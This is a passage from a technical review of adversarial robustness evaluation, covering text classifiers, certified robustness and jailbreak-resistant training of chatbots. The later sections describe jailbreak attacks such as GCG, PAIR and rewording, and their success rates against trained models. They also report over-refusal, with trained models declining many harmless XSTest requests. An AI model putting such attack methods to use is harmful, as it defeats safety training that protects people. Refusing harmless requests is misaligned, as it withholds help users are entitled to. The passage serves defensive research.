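| AG News, full | 96,000 | 29.5% | – | 23.5% | – |
| QNLI | 105,000 | 20.7% | 18.9% | 20.2% | 23.0% |

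On QNLI, the differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. A temperature of 20 lowered the score by 6 points on the full AG News data but raised it by 6 on a tenth of the data. The gains are mostly on small datasets, so the method may work mainly when training texts are scarce. Seven rows are too few to establish this, and Raina and colleagues don't explain the AG News result. On the tweets, a temperature of 200 raised the score to 11.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 85.7%.

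The best temperature was similar for all four attacks on a given dataset, so a developer can choose the temperature with a single attack, as long as that attack is recalibrated and run on held-out texts.

### A benchmark without recalibration

Wang and Lin's benchmark gives high-temperature training far better scores. They compared seven defences on six datasets, using the default settings of TextFooler and TextBugger. The datasets cover film reviews, paraphrases, scientific entailment and commonsense questions. Wang and Lin set the training temperature to 10 and added a variant of their own, TTSO++. These are their results for DeBERTa on MR, the same film reviews that Raina and colleagues used:

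| Training | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.7% | 9.9% | 34.2% |
| PGD | 89.2% | 5.4% | 30.1% |
| FreeLB | 91.2% | 8.6% | 34.8% |
| TAVAT | 90.9% | 10.6% | 38.4% |
| Flooding-X | 91.4% | 6.7% | 35.5% |
| Label smoothing | 90.6% | 17.5% | 45.3% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 90.0% | 17.9% | 46.5% |
| High temperature | 90.3% | 47.8% | 56.8% |
| TTSO++ | 90.2% | 49.4% | 57.2% |

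High-temperature training gained 38 points under TextFooler, while PGD and FreeLB gained nothing. Neither the main text nor the appendix mentions recalibrating the models before the attacks. Raina and colleagues did recalibrate theirs, and at the same temperature they found much smaller gains on these reviews:

| Model | Wang and Lin | Raina and colleagues, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.9% → 35.3% | 21.0% → 25.9% |
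| RoBERTa | 6.8% → 42.4% | 17.0% → 22.0% |
| DeBERTa | 9.9% → 47.8% | 18.8% → 23.2% |

Most of the gain in Wang and Lin's benchmark is probably apparent robustness. A temperature of 10 is high enough to cause it. Training divides the logits by 10, so a two-class model needs a gap of 35 between them to reach 97% confidence. At test time the logits aren't divided, and a gap that large keeps confidence so close to 100% that TextFooler can't measure the effect of deleting a word such as "dull".

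This is an inference, since nobody has published recalibrated scores for these models. The two experiments also differ in other ways. Wang and Lin used version 3 of DeBERTa, tuned the learning rate and trained for four passes instead of five. Their ordinary models were much weaker under TextFooler. They don't mention gradient normalisation or report how much results varied between training runs. They don't state whether they removed the temperature before the attacks, though their released code could show this. If they kept it, the models would have had normal confidence and the inference would fail.

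Wang and Lin instead attribute the gain to high-temperature training softening the model's predictions, which they argue corrects the overconfidence that Raina and colleagues warned about. They say PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT often overfit to particular attack patterns without making the model less certain. But the softening happens during training, and the model can cancel it by enlarging its logits. Raina and colleagues' score of 56.6% before recalibration shows that a model trained this way can still mislead an attack.

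The number of queries also suggests that the attack behaved unusually. On MR, TextBugger used an average of 53 queries against DeBERTa with adversarial label smoothing and 118 against the high-temperature model, although the two models' accuracies were only 10 points apart. The count could be higher because the attack kept trying replacements without information about which ones helped.

On the two commonsense datasets, where the model chooses among three or five answers, the advantage almost disappeared. RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 58.0% to 59.2% on one and from 48.2% to 49.1% on the other. The attack made only about 16 queries per question on the first and 12 on the second, so it may have had too few options for the model's scores to matter much, or the method may not help on such tasks.

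Recalibrating the ordinary and high-temperature models and rerunning both attacks would show whether extreme confidence explains the gain. If DeBERTa's 47.8% fell to around 14%, the gain would match the 4 points that Raina and colleagues found. If it stayed near 48%, extreme confidence would not be the explanation. The test needs little hardware, since Wang and Lin ran all their experiments on one graphics card.

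### What TTSO++ adds

TTSO++ adjusts the temperature for each text:

$$T = T_{\text{base}} + \alpha H(p)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when the model is least certain. Wang and Lin set $T_{\text{base}}$ to 10 and $\alpha$ to 0.5. With two classes the entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature only varies between 10 and 10.35. (Their explanation is also inconsistent: in one place they describe lowering the temperature for uncertain texts, but the formula raises it.)

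TTSO++ nevertheless scored higher than a fixed temperature in all 24 comparisons on the four datasets without commonsense questions, by an average of 1.6 points. Neither chance nor a temperature change of at most 3.5% is a likely explanation for such a consistent lead. To find out whether adjusting the temperature matters, researchers could train several models with TTSO++ and several at fixed temperatures of 10 and 10.35, then recalibrate them all.

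### The same effect in images

Xuan and colleagues trained image classifiers at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and attacked them with changes too small to notice. They used PGD and C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner that in its usual form compares logits directly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a network trained from scratch gave these results:

| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | PGD | C&W |
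|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 0% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 0.6% | 39.8% |
| 30 | 95.3% | 91.1% | 43.4% |
| 100 | 95.1% | 94.3% | 37.3% |

The masking is certain here. At a temperature of 100, C&W found errors in at least 57% of the images on which PGD had failed. PGD could have found the same errors, because both attacks could change each pixel by the same amount.

Xuan and colleagues removed the temperature during the attacks so that it wouldn't weaken the gradients. But removing the temperature from a network trained with it makes the network overconfident. They explain their result by saying that the gradient becomes small and no longer points clearly towards any one wrong class, which is close to a description of gradient masking. They accept that the network isn't robust to targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen class.

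The rise in accuracy under C&W, from 19.2% to 37.3%, may include a real gain. But C&W was the weaker attack on the ordinary network, where PGD reduced accuracy to zero, so 37.3% may still be too high. Running PGD again with the logits divided by the training temperature would give a much better estimate, as would an attack based on the difference of logits ratio.

Xuan and colleagues also used a high temperature in adversarial training, but only in the loss on unaltered images. At a temperature of 70, accuracy under PGD rose from 42.6% to 49.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.7% to 84.3%. This gain is more believable because the loss on the altered images still used the normal temperature, which discourages extreme logits. They report only PGD for this experiment, so the gain needs the same check.

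### Label smoothing and Flooding-X

Label smoothing limits a model's confidence by changing the probabilities it learns to predict. With $C$ classes and a smoothing coefficient $\varepsilon$, the target for the correct class drops from 1 to

$$1 - \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon}{C}$$

With two classes and a label-smoothing coefficient of 0.1, the target probability for the correct class is 95%, which corresponds to a logit gap of 2.9. A larger gap raises the loss. Wang and Lin tried coefficients up to 0.5, where a gap of only 1.1 gives the lowest loss. Label smoothing therefore penalizes the huge gaps that high-temperature training encourages, so an attack should still be able to detect small changes in the scores.

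That makes its smaller gains easier to believe. On MR, label smoothing raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 9.9% to 17.5%. The adversarial version, which adapts the smoothing to account for adversarial changes, did about as well. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested the adversarial version on BERT and found gains on all six classification datasets, from 2 points on MRPC to 13 on a set of subjective and objective sentences. The two papers share a lead author and some results, so they are only partly independent.

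The gain could still come from tuning or luck. Wang and Lin don't explain how they chose the smoothing coefficient, and choosing it by its test score would inflate the gain. A convincing test would choose the coefficient on held-out texts, train at least five models with and without smoothing, and attack each at several temperatures. The temperatures should include values below 1, because a smoothed model may be underconfident. If extreme confidence plays no part in the gain, the scores should barely change with temperature.

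Flooding-X is a version of flooding, the method Zhu and Rao tested that sets a lower limit on the training loss. A limit of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90% for the correct class, so Flooding-X also discourages extreme confidence. Its results are inconsistent. For BERT on SST-2, Wang and Lin found that it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.6% to 11.6%, while Wang and Xiao's team found that accuracy fell from 6.3% to 4.1%. On that team's other five datasets, accuracy fell on three and rose on two.

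Wang and Lin argue that keeping the loss up prevents the model from learning fine distinctions. They cite Zhu and Rao as finding flooding ineffective, although Zhu and Rao's results under TextFooler were mixed. Recalibration is a lower priority here because there is no consistent gain to explain. It would be more useful to train several models at each of several loss limits, which would show whether the conflicting SST-2 results come from the settings or from chance.

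## Proving robustness instead of attacking

A better attack can lower an inflated score, but it can't show that no adversarial examples remain. For some models, a program can prove that no permitted change to a text alters the model's correct prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which such a proof succeeds.

### A lower bound to set beside the upper one

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robustness, because a text without a proof may still be safe. Adversarial accuracy is an upper bound. If both are measured for the same model, texts and permitted alterations, the true robust accuracy lies between them, and the gap shows how much is still unknown.

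In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues measured both for film-review classifiers. The attacker could replace every word in an IMDB review, each with one of up to eight near-synonyms. The median review had about $10^{31}$ altered versions, too many to check one by one. The upper bound comes from a genetic attack. The table shows a convolutional network's results on 1,000 reviews.

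| Training | Certified accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% | 7.8 points |
| Random synonym swaps added to the data | 0.3% | 35.2% | 34.9 points |
| Certified training | 74.2% | 75.0% | 0.8 points |

The two bounds also give a range for the gain from training. Certified training beat ordinary training by at least 66.3 points (74.2 − 7.9) and at most 74.9 (75.0 − 0.1). Judged by the attack alone, adding random swaps gained 27.3 points. But the true change could be anywhere from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 35.1, so the swaps may not have made the model any more robust. Its certified accuracy of 0.3% doesn't show that it is weak either, since the proof method may be too crude for it.

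### Interval bound propagation

Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every number inside the network. It starts by drawing a box around the vectors of each word and its permitted replacements, the same kind of box that Dong and colleagues compared with the convex hull. For the word in position $i$ and entry $j$ of its vector, the limits are

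$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S_i} v(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S_i} v(w)_j$$

where $S_i$ contains the word and its replacements, and $v(w)$ is the vector of word $w$.

Suppose an attacker may replace "dull" with "boring" or "drab", and the three vectors are (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 2). Both entries then range from 1 to 3. A linear layer multiplies the entries by weights and adds a constant. Its output is highest when entries with positive weights are at their upper limits and entries with negative weights are at their lower limits. The reverse gives the lowest output. After that comes a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It never changes the order of two numbers, so the program can apply it directly to the limits. For a layer with two outputs, the arithmetic is:

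| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | $2x_1 - x_2$ | $-x_1 + x_2 + 1$ |
| Lower limit | 2 − 3 = −1 | −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 |
| Upper limit | 6 − 1 = 5 | −1 + 3 + 1 = 3 |
| After the ReLU | 0 to 5 | 0 to 3 |

If the logit gap in favour of "negative" is the sum of the two outputs plus 1, its lower limit is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. The gap is positive throughout the box, so the classifier predicts "negative" for all three words. A longer text needs more boxes, but the program doesn't have to try combinations of words.

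The lower limit of 1 is loose, since the real gaps are 4 for "dull", 4 for "boring" and 5 for "drab". The calculation assumes that both outputs can be at their lowest together, but the first is lowest at the point (1, 3) and the second at (3, 1). If the final constant were −1 instead of 1, the real gaps would be 2, 2 and 3, so every prediction would still be correct, but the lower limit would be −1 and the proof would fail. The difference between the limit and the real gaps tends to grow with each further layer.

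Extreme confidence can't inflate the result, because multiplying all the logits by 100 also multiplies the limits by 100, and a negative lower limit stays negative.

Certified training uses the same limits to compute a worst-case loss, and minimises

$$(1-\kappa)\,L + \kappa\,L_{\text{worst}}$$

$L$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{worst}}$ is the highest loss the limits allow, and $\kappa$ sets the balance between them. In the first version of the example, the gap of 4 for "dull" gives an ordinary loss of 0.018, and the lower limit of 1 gives a worst-case loss of 0.313. With $\kappa$ at 0.8, the value used for IMDB, the total is 0.254. Nearly all of that comes from the worst-case loss, so training mainly raises the lower limit. Certified training may overstate the worst case, but unlike adversarial training, it can't understate it.

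The researchers began training with very small boxes and enlarged them gradually, because starting at full size lowered the convolutional network's certified accuracy by about 5 points. They also added a learned layer that rearranges the word vectors before the program draws the boxes, so that synonyms fit into tighter ones. Without this layer, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2% on held-out reviews.

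The next table gives certified and adversarial accuracy for three other models. On SNLI, the attacker could change only the second sentence of each pair.

| Model | Ordinary | Random swaps | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDB | 0.0% / 6.9% | 0.0% / 33.0% | 63.0% / 64.7% |
| Averaged word vectors, IMDB | 0.8% / 9.6% | 3.5% / 34.6% | 68.9% / 70.5% |
| Attention model, SNLI | 1.4% / 40.3% | 1.4% / 70.8% | 72.4% / 73.7% |

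On SNLI, training on random swaps did almost as well under attack as certified training, and the proven advantage of certified training is only 1.6 points. SNLI's sentences are short and so have fewer altered versions, which means random examples can cover a larger share of those versions.

Certified training reduced the convolutional network's clean accuracy on IMDB from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the data took two to four times as long. Once the network was trained, the proofs for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, compared with more than three hours for the genetic attack.

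These networks date from 2019 and are tiny by current standards. Jia and colleagues suggest that the LSTM did worse because it processes a review word by word, and the slack in the bounds grows with each word. BERT has many more layers than any of these models, and interval bounds are hard to scale to it.

### Voting over random copies

Randomised smoothing, the technique behind SAFER and RanMASK, avoids the problem of depth by treating the classifier as a black box. The classifier labels many randomly altered copies of a text, and the most common label becomes the prediction. If that label wins by a large enough margin, no permitted attack can change the prediction.

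Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, make the copies by replacing each word with a random choice from a set of up to 100 related words, which includes the word itself. If an attacker changes "dull" to "drab", the copies draw from the set for "drab" instead. The two sets mostly overlap, so most of the copies could have come from either text. For $R$ replaced words, the largest possible change in any class's share of the vote is

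$$q = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{R} q_j$$

where $q_j$ is the smallest overlap between the set for word $j$ and the set for any of its synonyms. The prediction is safe if

$$p_A - p_B - 2q > 0$$

with $p_A$ the share of votes for the correct class and $p_B$ the share for the runner-up. The 2 is there because an attack could lower the first share and raise the second.

Suppose a review has three replaceable words with overlaps of 95%, 90% and 90%. The product is 0.77, so $q$ is 0.23. If "negative" wins by 80% to 20%, the result is 0.60 − 2 × 0.23 = 0.14, and the proof succeeds. If it wins by 70% to 30%, the result is −0.06, and the proof fails.

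The guarantee is statistical because nobody can run the classifier on every possible copy. Ye and colleagues estimate the shares from 5,000 copies and subtract an allowance for sampling error, which limits the chance of wrongly certifying a text to 1%. With two classes the allowance is 0.046, so the 0.14 in the example is still enough. The allowance would be 0.33 with only 100 copies, and the proof would fail.

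On IMDB, SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% with BERT. With a convolutional network it reached 81.16%, compared with 79.74% for interval bounds on the same synonym list. The earlier 74.2% for interval bounds used a different list, so it isn't comparable with the 79.74%. Certified accuracy was lower on Amazon reviews with five possible labels, at 24.92% for SAFER and 14.00% for interval bounds.

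The size of the replacement sets is a trade-off. With 20 words per set, the convolutional network had 88.47% clean accuracy but only 65.58% certified accuracy, because small sets overlap less. With 1,000 words per set, the copies differed so much from the original that clean accuracy fell to 67.54%.

RanMASK needs no synonym list. As Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, it hides a set share of the words in each copy. A copy is then unlikely to keep every word an attacker changed, and keeping only some of them is often not enough to fool the classifier. The share depends on the task: in their attack tests, they hid 90% of the words for AG News and 30% for SST-2. For a text of $h$ words of which each copy keeps $k$, the chance that a copy contains at least one of $d$ changed words is

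$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}$$

The symbol $\binom{h}{k}$ counts the ways to choose $k$ words out of $h$. For a 40-word news item with 4 words kept and 5 changed, $\Delta$ is 0.43. The certificate then requires

$$p - \beta\Delta > 0.5$$

Here $p$ is a cautious estimate of the correct class's share of the vote, and $\beta$ is the correct class's share among copies that keep at least one of the words the attacker will change. Setting $\beta$ to 1 is always safe, but it makes the condition harder to meet. If the model classifies 91% of 5,000 copies correctly, $p$ is about 0.90, and with $\beta$ at 1 the result is 0.90 − 0.43 = 0.47, which is too low. Zeng and colleagues set $\beta$ to the overall share, 0.91, which raises the result to 0.51, so the text counts as certified.

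That shortcut weakens the proof because its justification averages over randomly chosen words, whereas an attacker would choose the important ones. Copies that keep the word "dreadful" are probably easier to classify than the average copy, so the true $\beta$ could be higher than 91%. The published certificates are therefore estimates, even apart from the 5% error rate allowed for each text.

RanMASK certified more than half of AG News items against changes to any five words when it hid 90% of the words, with a clean accuracy of 91.1%. TextFooler changed about nine words per item in Jin and colleagues' experiment, so a typical attack exceeds the five-word limit. On the short film-review sentences of SST-2, the best certified limit was two words, and clean accuracy was then about 10 points below its highest value.

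A certificate against any change can also cover changes that should alter the prediction. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" in a short review can reverse its sentiment, but a classifier certified against any one-word change gives the same answer to both versions. This is less of a problem when classifying news by topic, because the topic rarely depends on a single word.

Certificates can also expose robustness that is only apparent. When Zeng and colleagues hid 5% of the words, BERT scored 68.6% under TextFooler, compared with 51.9% when they hid 90%. But with so few words hidden, the certificate covered almost no changes. When they averaged the logits instead of counting votes, which gives the attack more information, the score fell to 13.2% with 5% of the words hidden and 47.3% with 90% hidden. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*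 (2023) likewise found that random masking worked best with a single masked copy and became more vulnerable as the number of copies grew. Its explanation is that the randomness mostly confuses the attack.

Work on random masking continues. *RobustMask* (2025) extends it to the models that rank search results.

### A "certified" score without proofs

*S-GBT*, the 2026 method by Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, trains convolutional networks and two-directional LSTMs on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions on ten topics. It penalises both how fast the output can change when the embeddings change and how sharply that rate can vary. For a shift $\delta$ in the embeddings, the change in each output is at most

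$$\sum_j M_j|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

$M_j$ bounds the first derivative for entry $j$, and $T_{jk}$ bounds the second derivative for entries $j$ and $k$.

For the same network, this bound can't be tighter than that of the researchers' earlier method, GBM, which appears in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, although they describe it as tighter. GBM's bound is the first sum alone, and the extra term can only loosen it. With one input, a shift of 0.5, $M = 2$ and $T = 4$, GBM limits the change to 1.0 and S-GBT limits it to 1.5. Any benefit has to come from how the penalty changes the network during training.

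Bouri and colleagues report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers. That figure is the convolutional network's accuracy under the PSO attack, an upper bound, and they don't report how many texts they could certify by proof. It also leaves out the texts that the network misread before the attack. Counting those as errors brings the score down to about 57%. The GBM scores seem to include them already, which reverses the comparison:

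| Model | Clean accuracy | S-GBT under PSO, as reported | S-GBT, share of all texts | GBM under PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% | 84.3% |
| LSTM, IMDB | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% | 84.3% |
| Convolutional, Yahoo! | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% | 67.3% |
| LSTM, Yahoo! | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% | 68.6% |

The reported 23.4-point gain for the convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers would become a loss of about 10 points. A real certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because a text must be classified correctly before it can be certified. Comparing the two is a quick way to catch this kind of mistake.

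### What a proof leaves out

A certificate based on a synonym list covers only the words on that list. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions*, argue that attackers can easily break such defences by using larger lists or by generating replacements with BERT. Test results support this. SAFER certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews, but its accuracy under TextFooler, which chooses its own replacements, was 39.5% in Li and Xu's comparison of defences. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* reports 9.5%. The tests used separately trained models, which may explain part of the difference. Neither result contradicts the proof, because TextFooler can use words that are not on the list.

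A model can raise its certified accuracy by relying on words that have no permitted replacement. About half of the 50,000 words in Jia and colleagues' vocabulary had none, and neither did any word outside it. The researchers deleted the out-of-vocabulary words from the IMDB reviews so that a model couldn't rely on them.

Wrong-sense synonyms cause the opposite problem. In one example, "I thought it was incredible" became "I figured it was unthinkable". A certificate for that review would require the classifier to call both versions positive, which few users need. Such entries make certified accuracy lower than it would be with a better list, and training against them may reduce clean accuracy.

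With smoothing, the proof applies to the vote over many copies of an input, not to the classifier's individual predictions. A developer who certifies the vote but releases only the classifier therefore has no guarantee. Releasing the vote multiplies the compute needed for every prediction. Zeng and colleagues used 100 copies per prediction even in their faster tests.

### When a certificate is worth its cost

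A certificate is most useful when the developer can list the input changes that matter, such as approved abbreviations or alternative spellings of product names. If these allow only a few thousand combinations, the developer can test them all without computing bounds. If there are more, interval bounds make sense for small networks, ideally ones trained with those bounds.

For BERT or DeBERTa, smoothing is the practical option, but it takes a lot of computation. Certifying 1,000 texts at 5,000 copies each takes 5 million runs of the classifier, while attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews with TextFooler takes about 1.1 million. The extra computation is easier to justify when a wrong answer has serious consequences and the developer intends to release the voting system.

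A good way to check whether adversarial training helped is to certify the adversarially trained model and attack the model without that training, using the same texts and permitted changes. If the first model's certified accuracy is higher than the second model's accuracy under attack by more than the sampling error, the gain is real for those changes. If it is lower, the question remains open, and a stronger attack on the adversarially trained model is usually more informative than another attempt at a proof.

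## Applying the checks to large generative models

A chatbot writes an answer instead of picking a label, which changes both the goal of adversarial training and the way to test it. Developers mostly use it to make a model refuse harmful requests, even when someone words them to get past its safety training (a jailbreak).

The attacker also has much more freedom. A synonym attack has to keep a review's meaning, but someone who wants harmful help can send almost any text that gets it. Since there is no predicted label to check, a person or a program has to read the answer and decide whether it is harmful. The attack success rate is then the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

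Testers also need a replacement for clean accuracy, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, like the classifier that answers "negative" to every review. They therefore measure general ability and over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests such as a question about stabbing a balloon.

### Training with shifted embeddings and activations

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, describe the usual training objective. For each harmful request, the training data contain a harmful answer $y_h$ and a refusal $y_r$. A search looks for the altered request $x'$ that makes the harmful answer most likely, and training minimises the average of

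$$\log P(y_h \mid x') - \log P(y_r \mid x') - \log P(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The first term lowers the probability of the harmful answer, and the second raises the probability of the refusal. The third uses an ordinary request $x_u$ and its answer $y_u$ to keep the model useful. The objective covers only the harmful answers in the data, but a model could word the same help in many other ways.

Searching over real text takes a lot of compute. R2D2, which trains against an attack on individual tokens, takes more than 100 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) instead shifts the request's embeddings within a small ball, much as FreeLB does for classifiers. Latent adversarial training (LAT) shifts the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Most of these shifts match no real text, so a model can resist them and still fail on a reworded request.

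MixAT combines real text with shifts. Half of its training batches, on average, start from reworded harmful requests and the rest from the plain ones. It then searches for the worst embedding shift around that starting point. For the reworded half, the altered request is

$$x' = r + \delta, \qquad r \in R(x), \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon$$

where $R(x)$ is the set of rewordings and $\delta$ is the shift.

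Dékány and colleagues compared the methods on Zephyr-7B, using 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The table gives attack success rates for rewording and for GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose extra tokens. The "any test" column counts a request if the model gave a harmful answer to it, either in its plain version or under at least one of six attacks.

| Training | Rewording | GCG | Any test | Harmless requests answered | Training cost |
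|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| CAT | 25.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| LAT | 30.0% | 20.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% | $8 |
| Rewording only | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| MixAT | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG examples | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

R2D2 used GCG in training and stopped it completely, but rewording still worked 65% of the time. Training only on rewordings left the model vulnerable to GCG instead. MixAT didn't use GCG in training but still reduced GCG's success rate from 85% to 12.5%. Using rewordings and shifts in separate batches instead of combining them gave an "any test" rate of 22.5%, compared with MixAT's 15%. The difference is only three requests, so this comparison alone doesn't show that combining them is better.

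MixAT also worked on larger models, lowering the "any test" rate from 100% to 15% on Qwen2.5-14B and from 100% to 7.5% on Qwen2.5-32B. As with classifiers, adversarial examples became less useful as the model changed during training. Generating them all in advance on the original model raised the rate on Llama3-8B from 25% to 52.5%.

MixAT took less total training time than CAT only because it trained for fewer steps, 300 compared with 760. Each MixAT step was slower, taking about 48 seconds compared with about 32 for CAT on the same hardware.

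The larger side effect is over-refusal. After MixAT training, Llama3-8B and the two Qwen models answered only 40% to 47% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test set for over-refusal, down from at least 98%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell by about 2 points or less, so a developer who checked only exam scores would have missed the problem. The effect also varies between training runs. Three Zephyr-7B models trained with MixAT, differing only in their random seeds, answered 63%, 74% and 88% of the harmless requests.

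Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration*, try to correct over-refusal after training. When a simple classifier inside the model misclassifies a harmless request as harmful, their method moves the request's activations towards those of ordinary requests. They call this calibration, but unlike the recalibration used to check for extreme confidence, it changes the model's answers. It could let through a harmful request that resembles a harmless one, so a tester has to attack the model with the correction switched on.

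### How much the score depends on the test

In *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) trace errors through every stage of a safety test, beginning with the size of the test set. Common sets contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 58%. With 20 successes out of 40, that range widens to about 34% to 66%.

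Results also vary when the attack is repeated. Dékány and colleagues attacked the same CAT model three times with new random choices, and the "any test" rate was 70%, 40% and 55%. MixAT's rate varied less, at 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%. The gap between the two methods is therefore convincing even with 40 requests. Beyer and colleagues accept that small test sets can reveal large effects, but confirming a difference of 10 percentage points takes many more requests and several runs.

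The choice of requests can matter even more. PAIR, an attack that rewords requests automatically, succeeded against R2D2 on 7.5% of the HarmBench requests but on 87.5% of 40 harmful requests from XSTest. Against MixAT, it failed on every request in both sets. The team that developed R2D2 also created HarmBench. Beyer and colleagues warn that a model looks more robust than it is when its training requests and target answers resemble those in the test. A fair test needs requests from a source that was not used in training.

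Small technical choices also change an attack's measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable setups. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as numerical precision and the template that formats the conversation. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the rate was 47%. A developer who used different setups before and after adversarial training could therefore measure a large robustness gain even if the training had no effect.

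Measured robustness also depends on how the model chooses each token. Most tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, but deployed chatbots usually choose among likely tokens at random. If each answer has a 2% chance of being harmful, someone who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Dékány and colleagues sampled ten answers per request from a Llama model trained with MixAT. Raising the temperature hardly changed the average attack success rate, but it made it more likely that at least one of the ten answers was harmful. A useful report gives both the average rate and the rate of getting at least one harmful answer.

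Attack budgets matter as much for generative models as they do for classifiers. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures attack success against the computation spent, using Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. Larger models took more computation to attack, but their robustness did not necessarily increase to the same degree. The type of attack also matters. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences they tested.

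### When the judge is wrong

Reading thousands of answers takes too long, so testers usually have a language model judge them. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges, from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, on about 5.3 million answers. Their attack success rates differed by as much as 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. At least one judge must have been badly wrong in those cases, but only human labels can show which.

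*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) supplies such labels. The researchers attacked four models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests and five methods. People then rated 6,642 of the answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. The scale ran from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rechecked 90 ratings by outside workers and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

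Human raters found only 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, or about 22%. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its other figures fit these counts.) The researchers then tested four other judges on a selection of answers that was half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 53% in one place and 57% in another. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because they were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong.

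Judges may still do better than chance on answers outside this selection. It left out everything StrongREJECT had rated safe, including the plain refusals that are easiest to recognise. Any harmful answers that were wrongly rated safe were left out too, so the audit can't measure how often StrongREJECT makes that mistake.

The errors it did find inflate attack success rates, making models look less robust than they are. The inflation is greatest for attacks that try many versions of a request, because each try is another chance for a false success. The "any test" rate is inflated in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, and its mistakes are independent, seven tests will produce at least one false success for about 30% of requests.

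To correct for this, the researchers multiply the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. A reported rate of 60% with a precision of 40% becomes 24%. In their example, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after this correction. The formula suits tests that stop at the first flagged answer. If a request produced ten flagged answers, each with an independent 40% chance of being harmful, at least one would almost certainly be harmful.

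To test a claim about adversarial training, evaluators have to measure the judge's precision separately for the trained and untrained models, because training changes how a model words its answers, which can change the judge's mistakes. Beyer and colleagues cite a defence whose answers drew more false alarms than those of the models it was compared with, which would hide part of a real gain. A model could also appear safer because it adds apologies or warnings that make a judge overlook harmful content. Beyer and colleagues recommend using more than one judge and checking about 100 answers by hand. For a trained model, some of those should be answers the judge labelled safe.

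### Classifiers built on language models

These problems mostly disappear when a large language model serves as a classifier, for example as a spam filter, because each input again has a correct label. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied whether size makes a model robust, using Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 classifiers with up to 14 billion. In the main experiments, GCG appended ten tokens to each text. For two tasks, the added tokens couldn't change the correct label, and for the others the researchers checked a sample by hand.

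Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On IMDB, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, one model was easier to attack than a model less than one-fiftieth its size.

Adversarial training helped at every model size. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 new examples to a pool, and trained on a mixture of altered and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same level of robustness, but they needed more computation overall because each round took much more.

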